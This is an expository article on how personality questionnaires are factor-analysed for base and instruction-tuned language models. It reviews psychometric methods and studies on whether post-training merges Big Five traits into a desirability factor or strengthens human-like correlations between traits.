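# Personality factor structure in base and instruction-tuned language models

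## How questionnaire answers from a language model are factor-analysed

A personality questionnaire asks people to rate statements about themselves, such as whether they are talkative or worry a lot. People who agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they are outgoing. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding such groups of correlated answers and inferring how many separate dimensions underlie a set of answers. Psychologists who applied it to the words people use to describe one another's character arrived at the Big Five, a widely accepted description of human personality by five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

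Researchers now give large language models the same questionnaires and analyse the answers in the same way. The result is a factor structure, which is a set of dimensions and the statements that belong to each. Studies disagree on whether, and how, this structure differs between a model that has only learned to predict text and the same model after its developer has trained it to act as an assistant.

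Factor-analysing a language model's answers does not require believing that the model has a personality. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, use words such as "trait" for systematic patterns in a model's output, without making any claim about an inner psychological state. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more sceptical. They argue that a language model's score has no established meaning because psychologists calibrated these tests on particular human populations. But they note that researchers can still investigate whether the theory behind a test explains the variation in models' answers as well as it explains the variation in people's.

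### Base models and tuned models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a very large body of text. A base model has only been through pretraining. Developers then adapt the base model in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, while preference optimisation makes it more likely to produce responses that human or automated raters prefer. Developers usually release the resulting tuned model under a label such as "instruct" or "chat".

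A base model and the tuned model made from it form a base-tuned pair. Pairs are useful because both models have the same architecture and pretraining, so post-training is the first explanation to consider when their answers differ. According to Ye and colleagues, however, most research concentrates on tuned models because those are what the public uses.

### From a statement to a table of answers

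The Big Five Inventory (BFI), a typical instrument, has 44 short statements, or items, which the respondent rates from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Psychologists call items with such ordered answers Likert items. An inventory is a questionnaire whose items are grouped into several trait scales, and a person's score on a trait is the sum or average of their ratings on that trait's items.

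Agreeing with a positively keyed item, such as "is talkative", raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "tends to be quiet", lowers it. Before adding up a scale, the researcher recodes each reverse item by subtracting the rating from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. Reverse items are included partly to expose acquiescence, a tendency to agree with items whatever they say. But as Sühr and colleagues point out, a model that gives every item the same rating can end up near the middle of each scale once the reverse items are recoded. Human averages also lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample, so a human-like average profile is weak evidence of anything and much easier to produce by accident than human-like correlations between answers.

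To administer an item, a researcher puts the statement and the rating scale in the model's prompt. Tuned models generally respond with a rating. A base model may instead continue the text with another questionnaire item, so the prompt has to look like a document in which a rating comes next. The researcher can let the model write freely and extract the number afterwards, or use constrained decoding, which forces the model to output one of the permitted answers. They can also read the probabilities that the model gives to the digits 1 to 5. When answers are sampled, the temperature setting controls how varied they are. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

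The answers go into a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. A single row is not enough for factor analysis, because correlations between items can only be computed when answers vary between rows. In a human study the rows are different people, while in a study of language models they might be different models or one model under many different prompts. This choice greatly affects the results.

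Some researchers combine the item answers into trait scores before looking for structure. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), which uses the BFI, each data point is a set of five trait scores. These scores can show that two traits are correlated, but not that the nine conscientiousness items have split into two groups, because the scoring has already merged those items into one number.

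### From correlations to factors

The next step is to correlate every column with every other. For the 44 items of the BFI this gives 946 different correlations, each between −1 and 1. Factor analysis tries to account for all of them with a few unobserved variables, the factors. Sühr and colleagues give the standard equation for one item and one factor:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

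Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $\xi$ is the respondent's position on the factor, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for the item and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the answer that the factor does not explain. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the item depends on the factor. If all variables are standardised, two items with loadings of .7 and .6 on a single common factor should correlate at .7 × .6 = .42. The software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

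Many studies instead use principal components analysis, which builds weighted sums of the observed answers and makes no assumption about what causes them. In *Risky Business*, van der Eijk and Rose (2015) complain that applied researchers often confuse the two methods, which don't always lead to the same conclusions.

Loadings are not unique, because a researcher can rotate the factors, like turning the axes of a graph, without changing how well they reproduce the correlations. Rotation makes the result easier to read, ideally with each item loading strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the rest. Varimax, the most common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique methods let them correlate. This matters for any claim about traits merging, because five varimax factors would be uncorrelated even if the five traits were not independent. Checking whether the traits are independent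 requires an oblique solution or the intertrait correlations, which are calculated between scores on different trait scales.

The opposite pattern is a general factor, on which nearly all scales load. It is easiest to see before rotation, because varimax tends to spread it over several factors. If it separates socially desirable answers from undesirable ones, it is a desirability factor.

In exploratory factor analysis, the software can attach any item to any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and tests how well that model fits the data. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), where values near 1 indicate a good fit, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where values near 0 do.

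### Deciding how many factors there are

Each candidate factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers it explains. In a components analysis, the eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 explains as much as one average item. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. The rule is popular mostly because it is the default in common software, but methodologists almost unanimously reject it.

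A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The researcher looks by eye for the bend where the steep curve flattens, and keeps the factors before it. Parallel analysis instead compares the eigenvalues with those from randomly generated data with the same number of rows and columns, and the researcher keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger. *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale* reports that the first four eigenvalues were 14.97, 1.51, 0.57 and 0.36, against random thresholds of 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. The fifth, at 0.15, fell below its threshold of 0.20, which supported keeping four factors. But the first eigenvalue was about ten times as large as the second, so it is also fair to describe the data as having one dominant factor. The same ambiguity can arise with language models.

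The rules can also give different numbers of factors. In *Implicit leadership and multidimensional imitation*, a study of Chinese university students, parallel analysis indicated six factors and the scree plot five. The researchers chose five because the sixth was weak and hard to interpret.

Van der Eijk and Rose tested these rules on Likert items by simulating 2,400 datasets that each had exactly one underlying dimension. The Kaiser rule very often indicated more than one. Parallel analysis did better but still had a high risk of overcounting with ordinary (Pearson) correlations or with more than eight items. This happens partly because five-point ratings are coarse, which can shrink the correlation between items whose answers pile up at opposite ends of the scale. The analysis then produces extra factors that separate the two kinds of item. Polychoric correlations, which estimate the relation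 between the continuous variables assumed to underlie the ratings, reduced the risk but did not remove it.

They also found that overcounting was worse when items differed widely in their average ratings, and slightly less likely when the answers contained more random noise. If post-training makes a model's answers less noisy, or pushes the average ratings of different items further apart, the tuned model could therefore show more factors than its base model even if the underlying dimensions are the same.

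Replication is a stricter test. The researcher randomly splits the respondents into two halves, extracts the factors from each half separately, and keeps only those that appear in both.

### Measures for comparing two sets of answers

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not random error. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha. Take a scale of $k$ items, and let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the total score and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of item $i$. Alpha is then

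$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_T^2 - \sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. The more the items move together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha comes to 1. Alpha also rises simply because a scale is longer, and a high value doesn't prove that the items measure only one thing.

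McDonald's omega uses the loadings instead. For standardised items with one factor it is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the part of item $i$'s variance that the factor does not explain. Unlike alpha, it doesn't assume that all items load equally. A variant, hierarchical omega, gives the share of the total score's variance that comes from a general factor alone. It is therefore a direct measure of how dominant such a factor is.

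Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two sets of loadings, $a$ and $b$, on the same items:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A congruence coefficient of 1 means that the loadings are proportional, and many researchers treat values above about .95 as a match. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) used the coefficient to compare components from 18 language models with the Big Five components from human survey ratings. None of the models produced a separate component for neuroticism or for intellect (another name for openness); both were most congruent with the first component. Congruence is still 1 if every loading in one group is half as large as in the other, so two models can have the same structure by this measure even if one gives far noisier answers.

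Discriminant validity is the degree to which scales for different traits give distinguishable scores. An agreeableness scale has very little discriminant validity if it correlates with conscientiousness as strongly as its own items correlate with each other.

The most demanding comparison is measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the factor in the same way in two groups. In its full form, which Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, it says that respondents with the same position on the factor must have the same distribution of answers, whichever group $g$ they belong to:

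$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Metric invariance, one of the weaker versions, requires only equal loadings and lets the constants and the noise differ. Researchers usually test invariance by fitting a confirmatory model to both groups and checking whether the parameters differ by more than chance. Without invariance, a claim like "the tuned model is more agreeable than the base model" has no clear meaning, because the agreeableness items may be measuring different things in each model.

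### What human answers look like

Human answers, the reference point for language models, give five recognisable factors whose scales correlate modestly. Rentfrow, Jokela and Lamb (2015), in *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain*, analysed BFI answers from 386,375 people. Principal components analysis with varimax rotation gave five components, and the items of each trait loaded together. Alphas ran from .77 for agreeableness to .86 for extraversion. The absolute values of the ten correlations between traits averaged about .17, and ranged from .02 (conscientiousness with openness) to .34 (extraversion with neuroticism, which correlated negatively).

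Correlations are somewhat higher in other samples. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, they averaged .33 for the 44-item version, and all were below .5. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, report that correlations above .2 are common and that the five-factor structure recurs across countries and languages. But Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, note that the model fitted poorly among the Tsimane, an indigenous population in Bolivia.

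The correlations also depend on what counts as a respondent. When Rentfrow and colleagues used the average scores of 380 local districts instead of individual people's scores, the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness rose from .25 to .52, and the correlation between agreeableness and openness fell from .05 to −.38.

The correlations between traits are modest, but people who score high on one desirable trait tend to score high on the others and low on neuroticism. A general factor of personality summarises this tendency. Psychologists have argued for years about what this factor is.

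Dunkel and colleagues argue that the general factor of personality is real. They combined average trait correlations from 212 datasets, covering 414,117 people, with a meta-analysis of psychological resilience. A model with five independent traits fitted very badly (CFI .54), while one with a general factor above two intermediate factors fitted well (.97). This is good evidence against strict independence, but traits can correlate for many reasons. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, identify the factor with social effectiveness, the ability and motivation to behave in ways that others approve of. They cite an almost complete overlap (.88) with trait emotional intelligence. People report that trait about themselves too, so a flattering self-image could inflate both measures. They also cite a link to likeability as rated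 by peers, which is harder to explain by a flattering self-image.

The rival view is that the factor mostly reflects how people respond to flattering and unflattering wording. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, tested this with items reworded to sound neutral. For example, "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order." Adding a general factor to the five-factor model raised the CFI from .72 to .84 with a standard inventory, the BFI-2, but only from .86 to .88 with the neutral English inventory. This is strong evidence that wording produces much of the general factor, although neutral wording might also remove some real content, and Bäckström and Björklund leave open whether the factor contains something trait-like.

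A general factor can also have other explanations. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, trace one to items about how *well* someone does things, as opposed to how often. *Higher-order factors of personality* shows that scales can correlate merely because their items blend several independent traits. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, warns psychologists against treating hierarchies of factors as real just because the mathematics produces them. The same doubts apply to a general factor in a language model's answers.

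### What post-training could change

Suppose an inventory has 20 items, four for each of five traits, and the researcher has recoded them all so that a high rating is the desirable one. The invented numbers below show four patterns that might emerge. The last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Five factors | One factor | Pure noise | Five factors, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
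| Correlation of two items for the same trait | .40 | .40 | .00 | .10 |
| Correlation of two items for different traits | .10 | .40 | .00 | .025 |
| Eigenvalues | 3.8, four of 1.8, fifteen of 0.6 | 8.6, nineteen of 0.6 | twenty of 1.0 | 1.7, four of 1.2, fifteen of 0.9 |
| Cronbach's alpha of each trait scale | .73 | .73 | .00 | .31 |
| Intertrait correlation | .18 | .73 | .00 | .08 |

Alpha is identical in the five-factor and one-factor patterns, so good reliability does not indicate whether the traits are distinct. The eigenvalues and intertrait correlations do differ between the two patterns. In the noisy pattern, the five traits relate to each other exactly as in the clean five-factor pattern, but random error has shrunk every observed correlation, an effect known as attenuation. With 200 respondents, random data alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of around 1.6, so parallel analysis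 could easily retain one factor, or none, when there are really five.

Post-training could change the results in three ways. It could change the number of factors, for instance from five to one. It could keep the number the same but change the intertrait correlations, so that nearly independent traits become more closely linked. Or it could change only the reliability of the answers. In that case the intertrait correlation in the table would rise from .08 to .18, and extra factors might seem to appear, even though the relations between the traits themselves stayed the same.

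## The view that post-training merges traits into one desirable-answer factor

One view is that post-training reduces the number of personality factors. A base model's answers may reflect several distinct traits, but tuned models would differ mainly in how desirable their answers are. A tuned model that rated itself as more considerate than another would also rate itself as more diligent, more curious and calmer. A factor analysis would then find a desirability factor, even though the scales cover different traits.

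### Why assistant training might bundle traits

Developers want assistants to be considerate, thorough, curious and calm. In Big Five terms, that means high agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and low neuroticism. Raters usually judge a response as a whole, so preference optimisation trains these qualities together. For example, if a friendly and thorough response beats both a rude one and a careless one, training favours both friendliness and thoroughness. The model may end up with one general description of a good assistant, and could then rate each questionnaire item by how well it fits that description, whichever trait the item belongs to.

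Average scores are consistent with this account. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies and conclude that language models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Results for extraversion are mixed, perhaps because an assistant has less need to be outgoing. Zierahn and colleagues suggest that developers' shared safety constraints and system instructions may give different models similar profiles.

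In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, for example, researchers gave the BFI 20 times to each of three tuned OpenAI models and compared the averages with those of a human sample. The last column below gives the difference between GPT-5's average and the human average in human standard deviations.

| Trait | Human average | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 minus human, in standard deviations |
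|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | −1.1 |

The size of the bias also depends on the situation. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues studied this in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024). They found that answers moved toward the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model worked through more items, according to Contreras (2026) in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The items together seemed to trigger the shift by revealing that the model was taking a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening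 Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* describes the same kind of bias in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with larger effects in more recent models. These models are now several generations old, so the exact sizes may not apply to current ones.

### From higher averages to merged traits

Desirable averages do not show that traits have merged. A correlation depends on how respondents differ from one another, and adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves those differences unchanged. A simple model of the scores makes the point precisely. Suppose the researcher has reversed the neuroticism scale, so that a high score is desirable on every trait, and write the score of respondent $r$ on trait $t$ as

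$$X_{rt} = \mu_t + d_r + s_{rt}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score on the trait, $d_r$ is how much more desirable the respondent's answers are than average across all traits, and $s_{rt}$ is whatever is particular to that respondent on that trait, including random error. If these parts are independent, and $V_d$ and $V_s$ are the variances of $d$ and $s$, the correlation between any two traits is

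$$r = \frac{V_d}{V_d + V_s}$$

The average $\mu_t$ does not appear in this formula. The invented numbers below show what could happen to the correlation when post-training raises every average by one rating point.

| | Rise in average | Shared variance $V_d$ | Trait-specific variance $V_s$ | Intertrait correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | none | 0.01 | 0.04 | .20 |
| Tuned models, all shifted equally | 1 point | 0.01 | 0.04 | .20 |
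| Tuned models, some shifted much more than others | 1 point | 0.46 | 0.04 | .92 |
| Tuned models, shifted equally and with fewer differences on single traits | 1 point | 0.01 | 0.0009 | .92 |

If post-training shifts all models equally, the factor structure stays the same. The traits merge when some models shift further than others, because a model that moves further on one trait also moves further on the others. The argument from assistant training therefore depends on developers differing in how strongly they train for a good-assistant style. But the same correlation can arise when models become more alike. If post-training removes most of the differences on single traits, even a tiny remaining difference in overall desirability will dominate the correlations, making the desirability factor look much stronger even though it has not grown.

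Very strong post-training could even prevent a single desirable-answer factor from appearing. If every tuned model gave the most desirable answer to every item, answers would not vary between models, so the items could not correlate.

Job applicants provide a human parallel for the unequal shift. Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big Five in Personnel Selection*, compared the answers of applicants with those of students. The five-factor structure fitted the students but not the applicants, whose answers produced an "ideal-employee" factor that combined items from several traits. Applicants all have a reason to look good, but they presumably differ in how much they exaggerate, which affects their answers on every scale. The comparison is suggestive, though students and applicants may also differ in other ways. Comparing a base model with its tuned version largely avoids this problem.

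Salecha and colleagues' findings suggest another way $d$ could vary. If a model's answers become more desirable as it sees more items, a table that mixes answers from short and long questionnaires will contain large shared differences, even if every row comes from the same model. The traits would appear to merge because of how the researcher administered the test.

Every model in a group can have a desirable personality profile without the differences between them running from less to more desirable. The three OpenAI models all have high conscientiousness and low neuroticism by human standards, but GPT-5 has the highest scores of the three on both traits. A desirability factor would predict that the most conscientious model has the lowest neuroticism. However, three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the differences in neuroticism are small.

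### Merged scales in a sample of 244 models

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of merging. The researchers first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning how well the items represent the traits and suit the respondents. Some items written for humans, such as one about leaving one's belongings around, make little sense for a language model. The original items did not reach sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families.

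The answers did not reproduce the five-factor structure. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher. The average correlations in the British and Chinese samples described earlier were .17 and .33. Scales that correlate at .92 have almost no discriminant validity, so a researcher could replace the four scores with one and lose very little. Zierahn and colleagues do not name the four traits in their abstract. The average profiles suggest that extraversion is the one left out, but this is a guess.

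Random measurement error limits the correlation between two scales to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a correlation of .92 is hard to obtain from ordinary scale scores. When Contreras gave the BFI to 25 models, Cronbach's alpha across models was .78 for openness and .80 for neuroticism, which would limit their correlation to about .79. Either the scales in the larger study must have been considerably more reliable, or the .92 refers to correlations between estimated factors, which exclude much of the random error.

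Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, which limits how large the desirability differences can have been. If the inventory used five-point ratings, the total variance was at most 4, which would require half the scores to be 1 and half to be 5, so the variance between models was at most 0.12. If the correlations also compare one model with another, a correlation of .92 leaves a variance of at most about 0.01 for everything specific to a single trait. Apart from their overall desirability, the models would then typically have differed on a given trait by less than a tenth of a rating point.

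On that reading, the result looks more like the last row of the table of invented numbers than the row with unequal shifts, and the traits merge mainly because the models hardly differ on any trait separately. If the correlations instead come from repeated answers by the same model, they describe how that model's answers fluctuate, not how models differ (see the section on the choice of respondents below).

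The adapted items could also have contributed to the merging. Adapting them removes the objection that the five factors disappeared only because the questions were absurd for a language model. But an assistant does fewer kinds of things than a person, so adapted items may overlap. To take a hypothetical example, if an item about keeping a tidy desk becomes one about well-organised responses, and an item about comforting friends becomes one about considerate responses, both now measure the quality of a response. Such rewriting could by itself raise the correlation between scales. Giving the same adapted items to people would help to check this, since their answers should still produce something close to five factors if the items remain distinct.

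### A "good assistant" factor among 25 tuned models

Contreras wrote new items about the behaviour of language models instead of using human traits. The 240 statements covered 12 candidate dimensions, including agreement with users, refusal of requests, hedging, warmth and creativity. Each dimension had 20 statements, rated on a five-point scale, and about half were reverse-keyed. In another 60 items, the model chose a response to a scenario, but the factor analysis did not include these. Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation and at a temperature of 1.0.

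Contreras used the first 15 runs of each model for exploration and the other 15 for confirmation. Each half had 375 rows, one per model per run. Because repeated runs of one model are not independent respondents, each row was weighted by 1/15, for an effective sample size of 25. Parallel analysis indicated 19 factors. Contreras judged most of these to be small by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five. The final instrument kept the 100 of 240 items that loaded at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on all the others.

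Contreras calls the largest factor Responsiveness and describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the 12 candidate dimensions. Earlier studies with Big Five items had reported a dominant factor that combined agreeableness and conscientiousness. Contreras suggests that the same variation appears as a single dimension when the items describe what assistants do. If so, we would expect the human traits to merge, because a human questionnaire divides one assistant trait into several.

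The rest of the solution fits this interpretation less well:

| Factor | Items kept | Share of total item variance | What a high score is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 8.0% | adapts to the user and engages |
| Deference | 26 | 7.8% | stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | 5.5% | refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | 5.0% | gives original and confident answers |
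| Verbosity | 19 | 4.9% | adds disclaimers, introductions and offers |

Responsiveness explains barely more variance than Deference and only about a quarter of what the five factors explain together. In an oblique solution like this one, a general factor should produce high correlations between the five factors. The largest was .38, between Deference and Verbosity. Guardedness correlated with no other factor above .09 in absolute value. Responsiveness correlated at −.35 with Boldness, and a single desirability factor would not produce this negative correlation, since original and confident answers are presumably desirable too.

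There is also little evidence that Responsiveness is the factor that the Big Five scales merge into. None of the 25 correlations between the new factors and the BFI traits remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest was .53, between Boldness and extraversion. But with only 25 models, the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. For example, an observed correlation of .47 is compatible with a true value from about .1 to .7.

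The published item list raises a more basic doubt about Responsiveness, which is not the broadest factor in the final instrument. Its 29 items come from only seven of the 12 candidate dimensions, and three of those dimensions supply 21 of the items. The 26 Deference items come from ten dimensions. The figure of 11 dimensions may be based partly on items that the selection rules later removed.

A model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, which include both treating a user's instructions as a starting point and following them exactly as stated. A good assistant might reject either statement, but it is unclear why rejecting both would make a model responsive. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest score, 1.49, meaning it rated the statements 4.51 out of 5 on average. The factor could therefore partly reflect acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their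 content. About half of the original items were reverse-keyed relative to the 12 candidate dimensions, but all the items in this factor run in the same direction, so the score cannot separate acquiescence from content. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the internal consistency of the scales.

The evidence for the five factors is mixed. Their loadings were nearly the same in both halves of the data, with congruence coefficients of at least .957. But the two halves contain different runs of the same 25 models, and the models' factor scores were almost identical across runs, with correlations of at least .965. This makes high congruence much easier to achieve than in a human study that splits the respondents. A harder test repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In 13 of these analyses, every factor had a congruence of at least .90 with the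 original. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for Verbosity fell to .611.

Confirmatory fit was poor. A model in which each item belongs to one factor had a CFI of .528, and one that also allowed loadings on other factors reached .646, both below the minimum of .90 that Contreras had set in advance. The large number of items partly explains the low values, since a version with only six items per factor reached .813, still below the minimum.

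Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. The 25 models answered 20 realistic user prompts five times each. Three language models rated the responses, and 151 people rated a subset. Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .18 with the human ratings and at .53 with the language models' ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at .59. The difference between the first two correlations was statistically significant (p = .042), but only without correction for testing several factors. Response length and formatting did not explain the link between self-reports and the language models' ratings. Contreras suggests that training may give models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. This would support the first step of the merging argument, that models learn a desirable self-description, but it does not show that this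 self-description affects all traits at once.

### Whether post-training is the cause

To show that post-training merges traits, a study has to find more merging in tuned models than in their base models. Contreras's study cannot do this because all 25 models were tuned, and a factor that appears in every tuned model could have been there before tuning. The new items also covered behaviours that earlier research had described as shaped by post-training, so we should expect the factors to resemble things developers train for.

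Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and concluded that post-training systematically moved Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits. This is better evidence than a comparison of tuned models with people, but it only concerns averages. In their abstract, they report that four traits collapsed for the language models as a group, without giving separate results for base and tuned models. It is therefore unclear whether tuning produced the correlations of .92 or whether base models alone would show them too. If the factor analysis included both kinds of model, the difference in their averages could also have produced part of the merging, as the later section on the choice of respondents explains.

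The traits may already be merged before post-training. Base models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the general factor found in human answers. If so, post-training could raise the average scores while leaving that factor unchanged or even weakening it. A general factor in base models is also central to the opposing view, that post-training separates dimensions that base models fuse.

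## The view that post-training strengthens human-like correlations between traits

Post-training could strengthen the correlations between traits without merging the traits. Among people, more agreeable respondents tend to be slightly more conscientious and less neurotic. These correlations might be weak in a base model's answers and much stronger in a tuned model's, with five separate factors in both. The merging view instead predicts high correlations between nearly all traits, including pairs that are almost unrelated in people. Support for the strengthening view therefore requires that correlations grow after post-training and that the pairs most strongly correlated in people are also the most strongly correlated in the tuned model.

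Two studies that compare base models with their tuned versions report stronger links between traits after post-training. One examines how the Big Five relate to self-regulation, and the other examines what models infer about real people from their questionnaire answers. Neither tests the correlations among the Big Five themselves.

### Self-regulation and the Big Five in six pairs

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo families and had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers used three system prompts (general instructions placed before the questions) and three temperatures, and ran each combination three times, for 27 outputs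 per item.

They first used Levene's test to compare how much the scores varied around each group's median. The tuned models varied less in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation. The difference for agreeableness was not significant (p = .54).

The Levene tests support this fall in variability, but its size is unclear. In their introduction, Han and colleagues put it at 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, without naming the measure. A figure caption instead gives a fall of 60–66% in the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. For normally distributed scores, the median absolute deviation is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so both would fall by the same percentage. The smaller figures might refer to standard deviations and the larger ones to a squared measure, but this fits only the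 Big Five figure. A 40% fall in the standard deviation is a 64% fall in the variance, which is within the caption's range, but a 45.1% fall becomes 70%, which is outside it. The difference could also arise if most of the tuned models' scores cluster tightly and a few lie far away, because outliers affect the standard deviation much more than the median absolute deviation. The abstract of the version for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, also called *The Personality Illusion*, repeats the general conclusion without either set of figures.

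The evidence about links between traits comes from a multiple regression that Han and colleagues ran separately for the base and tuned models. It estimates how self-regulation changes with one Big Five trait when the other four stay constant. The table gives the coefficients with their 95% confidence intervals, except for three traits in the base models, for which the researchers report only p-values.

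| Trait | Base models | Tuned models | Relation in human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | not significant (p = .068) | 15.23 (11.58 to 18.89) | positive |
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 (3.83 to 11.40) | 12.32 (9.23 to 15.41) | positive |
| Extraversion | not significant (p = .324) | 23.33 (19.05 to 27.62) | mixed |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 (2.74 to 10.46) | 11.36 (8.72 to 13.99) | positive |
| Neuroticism | not significant (p = .543) | −16.27 (−20.30 to −12.23) | negative |

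All five traits predict self-regulation in the tuned models, but only two do in the base models. The signs of these correlations mostly match those found in people. However, the strongest predictor in the tuned models is extraversion, the one trait for which results in people are inconsistent.

Han and colleagues describe the self-regulation scores as standardised. A coefficient of 23 would then mean that self-regulation rises by 23 standard deviations with each additional point of extraversion, which is impossible in practice. The coefficients make more sense as points on the questionnaire's original scale, which the researchers converted to a 1–5 range for their Levene tests. Unstandardised coefficients depend on how much the scores vary as well as on how closely they are related. However, if trait and self-regulation scores both became about 40–45% less variable, the two changes would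 roughly cancel out, so reduced variation alone would not double the coefficients.

A significant coefficient in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the coefficients differ. A rough test using the published intervals, assuming the two groups are independent, puts the tuned coefficient above the base coefficient by 1.9 standard errors for conscientiousness and 2.0 for agreeableness, which is borderline evidence of a difference. The difference is probably much clearer for extraversion, because the tuned coefficient is so large.

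Even these comparisons may be less certain than they look. Six models with 27 runs each would give 162 rows per group, but runs of the same model are not independent. Han and colleagues allowed for this when comparing average traits, but they describe the regressions on self-regulation as ordinary linear models. A few unusual models could strongly affect the result. Noisy trait scores also shrink regression coefficients, so more reliable answers could produce some of the increase, as the next section discusses.

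### What the regressions leave open

The regressions predict a sixth scale from the Big Five traits; they are not a factor analysis of the five. The sixth scale could become easier to predict while the correlations among the five traits stay the same.

The results in tuned models are also compatible with merging. In the simple model from the previous section, a trait score consisted of its average, a shared desirability part with variance $V_d$ and a trait-specific part with variance $V_s$. Suppose that self-regulation contains the same desirability part plus a specific part of its own, and that the researcher has reversed neuroticism. A regression of self-regulation on the five traits then gives every trait the same coefficient:

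$$\beta = \frac{V_d}{V_s + 5V_d}$$

This is positive whenever respondents differ in desirability. Without the reversal, neuroticism gets a negative coefficient of the same size. A single desirability factor would therefore produce the signs that Han and colleagues found, even if the model had learned nothing about how self-control relates to any particular trait. If all scales varied equally, a single factor would also produce coefficients of equal size. The actual coefficients are unequal, but differences in how much each scale varies could explain some of this.

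Another of their statistics does count against complete merging. When they used all six scores to distinguish base from tuned models, they calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how well the other predictors can account for each one:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of a score's variance that the other five scores predict. All six variance inflation factors were below 2, so $R^2$ was below .5 and no two scores could have correlated above about .71. A correlation of .92, which Zierahn and colleagues found among four merged traits, would give a variance inflation factor of at least 6.5. But Han and colleagues pooled base and tuned models for this analysis, and the noisier base models may have hidden higher correlations in the tuned models.

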